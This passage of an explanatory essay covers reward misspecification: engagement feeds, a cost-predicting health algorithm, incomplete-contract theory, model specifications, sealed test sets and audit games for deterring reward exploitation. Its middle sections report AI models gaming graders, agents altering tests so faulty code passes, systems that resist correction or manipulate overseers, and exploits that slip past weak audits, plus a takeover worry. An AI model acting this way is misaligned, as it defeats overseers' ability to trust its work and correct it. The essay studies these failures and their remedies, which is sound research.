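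Replies may explain part of the mismatch. Democrats liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but replied to posts that were slightly at odds with those values, perhaps because people reply to argue. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but if each reply counted 27 times as much as any other engagement, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total.

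That explanation rests on 961 acts of engagement by 149 people and remains untested, though Epstein and colleagues call for experiments to check it. They did not measure whether promoting posts at odds with users' values made anyone worse off, so any loss of welfare has to be inferred from the mismatch.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case is older and doesn't involve language models. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received prompts to consider others above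 the 55th percentile.

The programme was meant to help patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

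The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so comparing predictions with recorded costs would have revealed little wrong. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health, they found that Black patients at the automatic cutoff had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

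The distinction between first-order and second-order losses also applies to this cutoff. If the algorithm had ranked patients by illness, replacing the last patient above the cutoff with the first one below it would have made almost no difference, because the two would have been about equally sick. But the cost score placed some healthier White patients above the cutoff and some sicker Black patients below it. The researchers simulated swapping such pairs until none remained, which raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

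Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
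| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An algorithm that predicted illness instead of cost selected a group with about 40% more of the active chronic illnesses but a smaller share of total costs. Which algorithm is better depends on the purpose of the programme. The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was reasonable if the aim was to save money, although the researchers note that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing health crises.

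The evidence of harm is stronger than in the GPT-4o case, because diagnoses and laboratory tests showed that the algorithm passed over sicker patients. The welfare loss is still inferred, because the study did not measure how much healthier those patients would have been in the programme and relied on the health systems' assumption that patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Doctors also made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores without regard to race.

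The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The industry has changed more slowly than this result might suggest. In 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returned to the case and still described such algorithms as often designed to predict medical spending. Better tools for spotting the mistake are appearing. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The method could identify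 which of the three outcomes in the table would produce the least bias. A health system could run such a check before training a full model, but it would need to have recorded a better measure than cost.

### Models that pursue the score

Recent language models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes search for flaws in their own score, which neither the feed nor the health algorithm could do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of the model's reasoning that found many cases of cheating. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that a large group of OpenAI agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how an evaluation graded them.

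This behaviour weakens one of the protections against rare errors. In the three-output example, flawed outputs gained weight slowly at first because the policy seldom produced them. A model that can work out how the grader assigns scores can produce a flawed output deliberately, however rare it was before. This is closer to the adversarial failure that Gao and colleagues thought models in 2022 were not capable of.

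The harm to users has to be inferred here too, because METR studied the models' behaviour and not the welfare of people who rely on them. When a coding agent changes a test so that faulty software passes, the user may lose a few minutes if someone notices at once, or far more if the fault reaches customers. A count of cheating incidents doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Some researchers expect much worse. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned publicly of a substantial risk of an AI takeover. One argument for taking that risk seriously is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, so models can learn to game the grading.

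The argument combines a claim about what training teaches with a claim that AI systems will become powerful enough to take control. The evidence of cheating supports the first claim but has much less bearing on the second, and past cases provide no base rate for estimating the chance of a takeover.

Researchers also disagree about how soon that could happen. Ege Erdil, who studies the economics of AI, expects the full automation of work to be many years away. If he is right, developers probably have time to correct many faulty rewards before AI systems become that powerful. A slower timetable would not by itself stop models from learning to game their rewards, however.

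## What does the theory of incomplete contracts offer as a remedy?

A slower timetable would give developers time to correct faulty rewards, but they would still need a way to handle cases nobody foresaw. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a reward function is like a contract that can't cover every case, and that the ways people cope with incomplete contracts can guide AI developers.

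### Why rewards and contracts have gaps

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation, but real contracts leave gaps. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify whether the seller still owes the peas if a hurricane destroys the crop, or whether the buyer must pay if they arrive rotten.

A reward, like a contract, can have gaps, matching what people want only in the situations its designer thought about. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts have gaps with reasons rewards have them.

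| Why contracts are incomplete | The parallel for rewards |
|---|---|
| People can't think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering and design work costs too much |
| Courts can't observe or verify some facts | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the reward |
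| The parties leave disputes to a court | A third party fills the gaps later |
| One party hides information or keeps a term vague to gain an advantage | Designers hide information from the system, or the system tries to preserve its current reward |

Several of these reasons reflect deliberate choices and would remain even if designers made no mistakes. Economists therefore look for the best incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI developers should likewise expect gaps in every reward and design for them.

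Human agents have their own goals, so a principal has to give them a reason to put the principal's interests first. An AI system gets its goals from its designer, which weakens the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system acts on the stated reward. They call a system weakly strategic if it only pursues a faulty reward, and strongly strategic if it might also resist correction, for example by manipulating people. The reweighting formula already describes the weak case, since a policy can shift towards overrated outputs without having any goals of its own.

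This difference makes some remedies easier to apply to AI and others harder. Developers can change a system's reward without its consent, but they can't count on lawsuits or a bad reputation to deter it.

### Rewarding wider results

One remedy from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent". Suppose a shop manager could add $100 to profits by doing extra work that no contract could describe, and would do the work for anything over $30. A manager who receives 10% of profits would gain only $10, so they won't do it. If the manager buys the shop for a fixed sum and keeps all the profits, they gain the full $100 and will do the work. In theory this aligns the agent's interests fully, if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk.

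An AI system cannot pay, so the equivalent is to reward it for the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example is a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its reward could depend on the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as tagging accuracy. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the errors would have counted as only a few more wrong tags in an accuracy score. A reward that included the public reaction could have penalised them far more heavily.

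However, wider results are a noisy signal. One tag among millions has almost no visible effect on revenue, so it would be hard to learn from revenue which tags helped. A company's results can also differ from its users' welfare. For example, Twitter's engagement ranking promoted political tweets that users did not want to see. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the full version of this remedy amounts to giving the system people's true utility function, which developers do not have.

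### When the true objective is a poor reward

Even developers who know the true objective might do better to train on something else. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that detect diseases in chest X-rays. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers commonly build that trade-off into training by making the penalty for errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as large. They could instead train the program with equal penalties, so that it estimates the probability q of pneumonia as accurately as it can, and apply the trade-off to its estimates afterwards.

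With weighted training, the prediction that minimises the penalty is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The weighted penalty leads the program to predict 92% for a patient whose true probability is 10%, and 99% for one whose true probability is 50%. Because these predictions are close, training rewards the program less for telling such patients apart. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of both, and the program at first gives everyone a 30% chance. Learning to distinguish them would reduce the unweighted penalty by 17% but the weighted penalty by only 11%. Autor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two tasks, learning about the patients and choosing what to report. The weights give the right incentive for choosing what to report but can weaken the incentive to learn.

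The experiments covered seven sets of weights, on X-rays and everyday images, with five training runs for each method. Applying the weights after training gave a lower average weighted penalty in every case, even though weighted training aims to minimise that penalty. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and 27% for pictures of cats. The final classifications benefited less. Their value to the user rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but did not change for two other chest conditions.

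Users' trade-offs still matter, because ignoring them at both stages gave worse results than weighted training. In theory, weighting can also improve learning when probabilities are extreme, because it then strengthens the incentive to learn. Autor and colleagues showed that training on a correct objective can backfire, but they tested classifiers rather than reward models or chatbots, so their result doesn't show how often this happens with language models.

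*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for language models by treating reward design as a game in which the designer moves first and the model responds as the reweighting formula predicts. In its example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2 respectively. If the rewards equal the user's values and τ is 1, the neutral answer appears 23% of the time and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the designer exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral answer appears 69% of the time and average utility rises to 1.69.

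With only two answers, reducing τ to one third would have the same effect. The game becomes more informative when there are many answers and every reward must lie between 0 and a cap B. Raising the reward for output y slightly changes average utility at a rate of

π(y) × (utility of y − average utility) / τ.

The designer therefore gains by raising the reward for outputs with more utility than the current average and lowering it for outputs with less. The best reward is B for outputs whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for those below it, where the threshold equals the resulting average utility.

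This result assumes that the designer's measure of utility is correct. In practice the measure is a learned reward model, and in the three-output example the outcome then depends heavily on the cap. If B/τ is 4.6, good and flawed outputs both score above the threshold and receive the same reward. Good outputs therefore remain 99 times as common as flawed ones, and expected true value is 0.89. But when B/τ passes about 6.1, the average score passes 1 and good outputs fall below the threshold. Only flawed outputs then receive the reward, and expected true value drops at once from 0.95 to −0.55.

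Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold with two language models and two sets of prompts. It raised average scores by 0.10 to 0.32 points compared with the original reward. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those produced using the original reward in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods that sometimes tied would also score above 50%.

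### Who decides when the contract is silent?

If a contract can't cover a case, someone needs the authority to decide it. According to the economic theory of property rights, that authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect joint value more. For an AI system, this suggests leaving a choice to a person when their judgement matters most to the outcome.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to make a choice, from real authority, the capacity to make it in practice. A manager who can veto a plan but can't understand it has only formal authority.

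Giving the principal more real authority can also weaken the agent's incentive to investigate. Suppose an agent must spend 4 points of effort to find the best option and gains 10 points if the principal accepts its choice. If the principal overrules it with probability p, the agent expects to gain 10 × (1 − p) − 4, so investigating is worthwhile only when p is below 0.6. A principal might then get better work by staying uninformed, since this makes a promise not to interfere credible. For AI, this conflicts with the need for people who understand a system well enough to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present the conflict as a design problem and don't claim to have solved it.

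They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for help could indicate how well aligned it is. A poorly aligned system loses more of its own reward when a person overrules it, so it has more reason not to ask. Looking at which choices the system asks about would be a better test than counting its requests, because a strongly strategic system could easily exploit a count by asking often about choices it has little stake in and keeping quiet about the rest.

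Decision rights also depend on someone noticing that a case is unusual. In the three-output example, the reward model gives flawed outputs a score of 3 with high confidence, so the score would not prompt the system to consult anyone.

### Revising the reward

Parties to a contract who expect to learn more later can leave gaps on purpose and renegotiate. A human agent can demand payment for agreeing to a change, and the old contract sets the terms of the bargaining. Developers can usually just retrain an AI system, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a strongly strategic system might have to be "bought out" of its old reward. Making the system uncertain about its reward might avoid this, because human corrections would then give it useful information.

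Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later worked out when revision succeeds. Their method again uses sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of extra resources. If U is utility, C is resource use and sᵢ is the level of attribute i, then

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the recommender example, this is 1/(2sᵢ).

If the reward can include only some of the attributes, the overseer should, under the theorem, choose those with the highest sensitivities and value them as people would if the other attributes stayed at their present levels. Any efficient change that raises this reward then also raises utility, as long as the new state is close enough to the current one. This is because an efficient system lowers an unrewarded attribute only to free resources for a rewarded one, whose higher sensitivity means the same resources produce more utility.

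The next table continues the example from its starting point. The overseer checks each time revenue and engagement have risen by 1 point.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Sensitivity, revenue and engagement | Sensitivity, diversity and well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 18 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 0.125 | 0.086 | 19.7 |
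| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |

At (5, 5, 5, 5) the four sensitivities are equal, so the overseer stops the system at the best achievable state.

The checks have to be frequent compared with the speed of change. If the overseer checked only after every 2-point rise, revenue and engagement would go from 4 to 6 between checks and utility would fall from 19.7 to 19.5. The overseer would then have to reward diversity and well-being instead. If it waited until revenue and engagement had risen by 5 points, they would already be at 7, and utility would be back at 16.

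Revision can also stop before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose the attributes are at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where utility is 19.2, and the reward can include only two of them. Three attributes have equal sensitivity. Rewarding any two of them could lead the system to take resources from the third, which is just as valuable, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes together while the system holds all the others fixed. In this example, the system would raise one of the attributes at 4 and lower the one at 7.2 until both reach 5.83, which increases utility to 19.7. Pairing each remaining 4 with a 5.83 in the same way then brings all four attributes to 5. They prove that this procedure always converges to the best state, but it works only if the system can leave the other attributes untouched.

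All these guarantees assume that the system doesn't waste resources or obstruct its overseer. They also assume that the overseer sees every attribute and knows how much each one matters, including community well-being, which the designers left out because it was so hard to measure. This is less demanding than measuring well-being for the reward, which has to score every output. Revising the reward takes only an occasional judgement about which attributes have become most valuable, and a periodic survey of users might supply that. A survey would still come too late for harm that takes longer to appear than the time between surveys.

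Experiments suggest that revision can help even when these conditions don't hold exactly, as when Bakshi and Bose moved half of their labels to the planner's own trajectories.

### Terms that nobody writes down

The remedy Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasise most comes from law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room, but now a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around it, although their contract doesn't cover vases either. They know they could lose money, their job or their reputation if they broke it, and they might feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

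A rule such as "never break anything" could not replace this knowledge. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the carrier should probably let the vase break. If the patients regard the vase as sacred and believe breaking it would hinder their recovery, the answer may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing all these norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would judge to be wrong and give those actions a negative value, much as guilt does for people. A system that learned only its user's preferences wouldn't necessarily be able to predict these judgements, because norms belong to groups.

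Predicting what a community would condemn adds information that the original reward lacked. But the prediction is itself a learned proxy, so strong optimisation could still favour harmful actions that the prediction misses.

### Do language models already supply implied terms?

Language models learn about many norms from their training text. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, use the term normative competence for the ability to judge whether behaviour is appropriate in its context. They point out that existing models mostly reflect Western values, so a model might suggest an evening in a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. Norms also change, and a model trained mainly on pre-pandemic text might treat remote work as unprofessional.

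Developers now add written terms of their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public document that sets out how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and behave safely. The document runs to about 28,000 words, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). Human labellers follow it when they compare answers, and OpenAI teaches some models to reason about it before they reply. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and guiding it by cultivating good judgement.

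Such documents are incomplete contracts too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between values. It found some principles that contradicted each other and others too vague to separate good answers from bad ones. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms have to use discretion when principles conflict or give too little guidance.

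Implied terms help people make contracts because both parties can roughly predict how a court would fill a gap. The models in the stress test also filled gaps, but models from different developers had systematically different priorities. A user can't rely on a default as an implied term if it depends on which company trained the model.

Two findings are more encouraging. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* observes that leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI behave similarly, although Anthropic's document reads almost like a personal letter. Anthropic also found that training on a small set of conversations reduced misconduct to zero in a test of how AI agents act when they face an ethical dilemma. In those conversations the model only advised users about their own dilemmas, whereas in the test it had to act on its own using software tools. The training therefore carried over to a very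 different setting, as a grasp of implied terms should. But one test can't show how the model would handle every case its designers failed to foresee.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how well 16 models follow published specifications. They wrote test prompts for each statement in a specification and had language models judge the answers. When each developer's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models complied with Anthropic's specification 82% of the time, OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's 76% of the time, and Google's models complied with a set of rules for an earlier Google chatbot 64% of the time. The prompts deliberately included difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate how often the models broke the rules in ordinary use. All 16 models are older than today's best.

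The most revealing result involves a statement that the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, several models explained how to perform CPR, as the emergency required. The judges marked these responses as non-compliant because they were more specific than the statement's wording allowed, even though they served its purpose.

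If developers used those verdicts as a reward, training would discourage the CPR instructions. Ahmed and colleagues warn that imprecise wording can create a faulty proxy in this way, since developers increasingly produce rewards from written statements. A model may therefore start out able to supply sensible implied terms but lose them in training, because the reward enforces only the written terms.

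Developers respond partly by revising the text. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's specification as a living document, meant to be revised as new cases turn up. Tests are also becoming harder. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and puts models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Even so, GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence that models follow their specifications.

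### Is the analogy more than a metaphor?

Wang and colleagues call the 2018 paper mostly a conceptual framework. That is fair, since the paper contains no new theorem or experiment and leaves open how to build a system that reads social norms.

Later work has supplied some of the missing mathematics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved theorems about planned revision, and Wang and Huang based their distortion index on the economics of incomplete contracts and multiple tasks. Wang and colleagues also translate their game into a contract, in which the answer is the outcome of the agent's work, the reward is the payment, the cap B is the limit on what the principal can pay, and the KL penalty takes the place of the agent's cost of effort. This partly answers the worry that an AI system has no goals of its own, because the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is enough to create an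 incentive problem.

These models cover incentives and revision but not implied terms, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the most important part of their argument. Stanczak and colleagues develop the idea of implied terms for language models but deliberately leave out the technical details. The case for implied terms therefore depends mainly on how well language models handle unfamiliar situations, and the evidence on that is mixed.

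*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing AI agents through actual contracts, so that nobody has to rely on the agents' good intentions. Courts could apply centuries of experience to such contracts. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that outside penalties such as damages would transfer easily to AI, and an agent with no money or career loses nothing by breaking a promise. The penalty would have to fall on the company that runs the agent, and the company would then need another way to control it.

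Stanczak and colleagues raise a different objection to their own contract metaphor. A contract suggests two well-defined parties who only have to finish writing their agreement, but AI systems also affect people who had no part in choosing the terms. The researchers want those people to help decide what a system should optimise.

Suppose the overseer in the recommender example counts advertising revenue twice as heavily as each of the other attributes. Careful revision would settle at 7.6 for revenue and 3.8 each for engagement, diversity and well-being. Utility by the original measure would be 18.9 instead of 20, and the overseer would see nothing to correct.

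## Can audits find the errors or deter their exploitation?

An overseer who weighs people's values wrongly can't find the mistake by checking the results against the same weights. Someone has to compare the results with a separate measure of what people value. An audit is a costly, closer check of this kind on a system, its outputs or its reward model.

Audits can find errors in a reward so that developers can correct them, and they can make the remaining errors not worth exploiting. An audit may do one without the other. One careful investigation may find an error without deterring its exploitation, while frequent spot checks may deter a known kind of cheating but never uncover a new one.

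### Fresh labels on the optimised policy's outputs

The most direct way to find errors is to have people label the optimised policy's outputs. Developers ask people to compare a random sample of these outputs, then look for pairs where the reward model prefers the one people judged worse. They add the comparisons to the training data, retrain the reward model and resume optimisation.

The three-output example shows why the source of the sample matters so much. The table gives the number of outputs a person would have to check to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed one.

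| Policy | Share of flawed outputs | Outputs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| τ = 1 | 1.7% | 176 |
| τ = 0.8 | 3.3% | 90 |
| τ = 0.5 | 19.8% | 14 |

Optimisation makes the error more common and therefore easier to find. This does little harm in a training run that developers can discard, but more if people already use the system.

Developers can get some of the same benefit before training starts by having the reward model score 10,000 outputs of the reference policy and a person read only the 20 that score highest. About 10 of the 10,000 will be flawed, and all of these will rank at the top, so the person will almost certainly see several. This method finds overrated outputs but not underrated ones, and it misses any flaw too rare to appear among the 10,000.

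Correcting one error can expose another. If retraining lowers the score of flawed outputs from 3 to their true value of −2, expected true value at τ = 0.5 rises from −0.04 to 0.45. But suppose the reference policy also produces a second kind of flawed output once in 100,000 times, and the reward model scores it 4. After the first correction, this second kind makes up 1.8% of outputs at τ = 0.5 and 93% at τ = 0.25. Developers therefore need to collect new labels each time they increase the optimisation pressure.

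The method also depends on labellers recognising flaws. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges rejected only about 30% of the trained model's wrong answers to questions about stories. At that rate, the sample needed at τ = 0.5 rises from 14 outputs to 49. If labellers consistently prefer the flawed outputs, a larger sample doesn't help, and retraining reinforces the error.

### A sealed test set

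Once developers train on fresh labels, those labels no longer provide an independent check. A sealed test set is a fixed collection of problems that are never used in training. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proves a limit on how far measured progress on such a set can exceed real progress.

They consider a system that earns a reward whenever its predictions improve. Let L₀ be its average error at the start and L₁, L₂ and so on its average error after each step of training. The reward for each step is the fall in error, which is negative if the error rises. Adding up the rewards gives

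(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_T₋₁ − L_T) = L₀ − L_T.

Everything between the start and the end cancels, so the system can't accumulate reward without a real improvement.

A real test set contains a limited number of problems and measures the error imperfectly. Suppose the measurement is within Δ of the truth for every model that training could produce. The starting model can then look at most Δ worse than it is, and the final model at most Δ better, so

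measured progress ≤ real progress + 2Δ.

If Δ is 0.1 and real progress is 0.3, measured progress is at most 0.5, whether training took ten steps or ten million.

The size of Δ depends on the number of problems, n, and the number of possible models, N. If errors range from 0 to R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R × √( log(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

If errors lie between 0 and 1 and there are a thousand possible models, then at 95% confidence 2Δ is below 0.47 with 100 problems and below 0.05 with 10,000. Allowing a million possible models raises the second figure only to about 0.06. However, a large neural network may be able to memorise the whole test set, and Δ is then too big for the limit to be useful.

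Mittal and Gupta tested what happens when developers break the conditions of the proof, using models that learned to transform coloured grids.

| Departure from the conditions | Measured progress | Real progress |
|---|---|---|
| Counting improvements but ignoring setbacks | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Scoring the system on data it selected itself | about 30 | about 0.7 |
| Training directly on a test set of 24 problems | 2.39 | −1.50 |

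Ignoring setbacks lets a system earn reward repeatedly by forgetting something and learning it again.

Scores can also leak information about a test set. In another experiment, an attacker never saw the 200 test problems but could submit 8,000 models and see each one's score. By keeping whatever raised the score, the attacker made measured progress exceed real progress by 3.24, against an expected limit of 1.64. The theorem still holds, because Δ has to cover every model the attacker can reach, and repeated feedback had widened that range. Scoring each model on a fresh random part of the test set reduced the gap to 1.37, and rounding the scores or releasing only one score eliminated the gap. The attack also failed to exceed the limit when the test set had 3,200 problems or more.

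These experiments did not involve reward models or human preferences. Sealing a test set also prevents leakage without making the test cover the right things, and Mittal and Gupta likewise warn that their guarantee doesn't show that a test includes everything its users care about. A sealed set of the reference policy's outputs would still contain almost no flawed ones. For a reward model, it would be more useful to seal a set of prompts and have people judge each new policy's answers to them.

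### When exploitation stops paying

Deterrence doesn't require anyone to find every error. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime to language models. In Becker's theory, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal and colleagues don't assume that a model reasons this way. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

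Suppose an output that exploits the reward model gains g points over an honest one. Auditors check a share a of outputs, detect exploitation at a rate d when they check, and impose a penalty P when they find it. The expected advantage of exploitation is g − a × d × P, so it doesn't pay if

a × d × P ≥ g.

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, auditors who detect 80% of the exploitation they check need to audit 12.5% of outputs. If they detect only 10%, they have to audit everything. At 5%, even auditing everything isn't enough unless the penalty rises to 20.

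Audits can deter an AI system during training even though it has no money or career to lose, because the penalty is a deduction from the reward. In the three-output example, a flawed output scores 2 points more than a good one. With a penalty of 10 and 80% detection, auditing a quarter of outputs cancels that advantage. Auditing an eighth still reduces the share of flawed outputs at τ = 0.5 from 19.8% to 3.2%.

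False alarms make deterrence harder. If auditors wrongly penalise a share f of the honest outputs they check, honesty costs a × f × P on average, and the condition becomes

a × (d − f) × P ≥ g.

If audits catch 80% of exploits but wrongly flag 5% of the honest outputs they check, the audit rate needed to deter exploitation rises only slightly, from 12.5% to 13.3%. If they catch only 10% of exploits, the penalty would have to double even if auditors checked every output. Honest outputs would then lose an average of 1 point each, as much as exploitation gains, and the system might do better by refusing to answer.

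The condition must also hold separately for each kind of exploitation. Suppose auditors check 12.5% of outputs and, in those, detect one kind 80% of the time but another only 10%. On average, the first kind gains nothing, while the second keeps 0.875 of its 1-point gain. Training against this audit would therefore favour the kind that is harder to detect, just as training on a reward model favours outputs that the model overrates.

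### Why auditors stop looking

An auditor also needs a reason to keep checking. Suppose each audit costs the auditor 1 point, catching misbehaviour pays 20, and a share m of outputs misbehave. If audits always detect misbehaviour, the auditor's expected profit from each one is

20m − 1,

which is positive only when m is above 5%. When misbehaviour falls below that level, the auditor does better by stopping. Exploitation then becomes profitable again, so misbehaviour rises until auditing resumes. The two sides are in balance when 5% of outputs misbehave.

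Economists call this an inspection game. At equilibrium, the misbehaviour rate depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. If exploitation gains 1 point and the penalty is 10, the auditor checks 10% of outputs. Doubling the penalty to 20 halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves the misbehaviour rate unchanged at 5%, because the heavier penalty allows the auditor to check less often.

Raising the payment for a catch from 20 to 100 would reduce misbehaviour to 1%. If the auditor also pays for wrongly auditing an honest output, the general formula is

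misbehaviour at the balance point = (audit cost + false-alarm cost) / (catch payment + false-alarm cost).

With a catch payment of 20, a false-alarm cost of 4 therefore raises misbehaviour from 5% to about 21%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the balance isn't generally stable, so the two sides may keep moving around it instead of settling.

A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance, so that checks continue even when they find nothing. It can also plant known violations among the outputs. If these make up 5% of the outputs, auditing is always worthwhile in this example, even when the system itself produces no violations.

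### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested a third approach, in which the rewards keep being adjusted as both sides learn. They used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model, one as the solver and the other as the auditor. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote code or abstained. The auditor then read the code and either let it pass or wrote a test intended to make it fail. A separate set of reliable tests determined whether the code was correct.

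The researchers assigned a value to each outcome.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no objection | 1.0 |
| Wrong code, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct code, auditor wrongly objects | −0.3 |
| Wrong code, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

Under these values, a good auditor should make the solver more willing to try. With no auditor, attempting a problem is better than abstaining only if the code has more than a 55% chance of being correct. If the auditor catches half the wrong code and never objects to correct code, that threshold falls to 28%.

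The two models trained on rewards chosen by a controller, not directly on these values. In each of 80 rounds, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, and the solver trained first. The auditor then trained on new answers from the updated solver, much as developers collect fresh labels on an optimised policy. The controller then measured the value of the outcomes on other problems, and over time it chose more often the sets of rewards that had led to good outcomes.

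Training the solver and the auditor with adaptive rewards reduced the share of problems for which the solver submitted wrong code from 61.9% to 28.6%. Training the solver alone left the share at 62.2%, and training both models with two different sets of fixed rewards left it at 59.8% and 60.8%. Adding an auditor therefore helped much only when the rewards adapted.

Part of the improvement came from the solver learning when to abstain. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, it submitted wrong code 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than that version. Its results were worse than the original, untrained model's when scored with the researchers' table of values. The balance it had learned between trying and abstaining did not suit the new problems.

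The experiment is small, with one training run for each method. Programming also provides unusually reliable feedback, because running a program shows whether it works. A solver that writes medical advice would need a slower and less certain check, and mistakes in that check would affect the rewards of both models.

### When the audit weighs values wrongly

The table of values in the coding experiment is itself a proxy for what users want. Lewis-Sandy (2026) studies what happens when an audit uses the wrong weights in *The Two Genie Game*, which models a village with two genies. One tries to make people feel that it has granted their wishes, much like a system trained for approval. The other audits every wish for four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit) and chooses the action with the lowest weighted total.

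The second genie never does worse than refusing the wish, as measured by its own weights. But suppose the villagers say they value honesty above all else, and the genie gives greed very little weight. It may then grant a greedy but perfectly honest wish, which pleases the person who made it and later harms the rest of the village.

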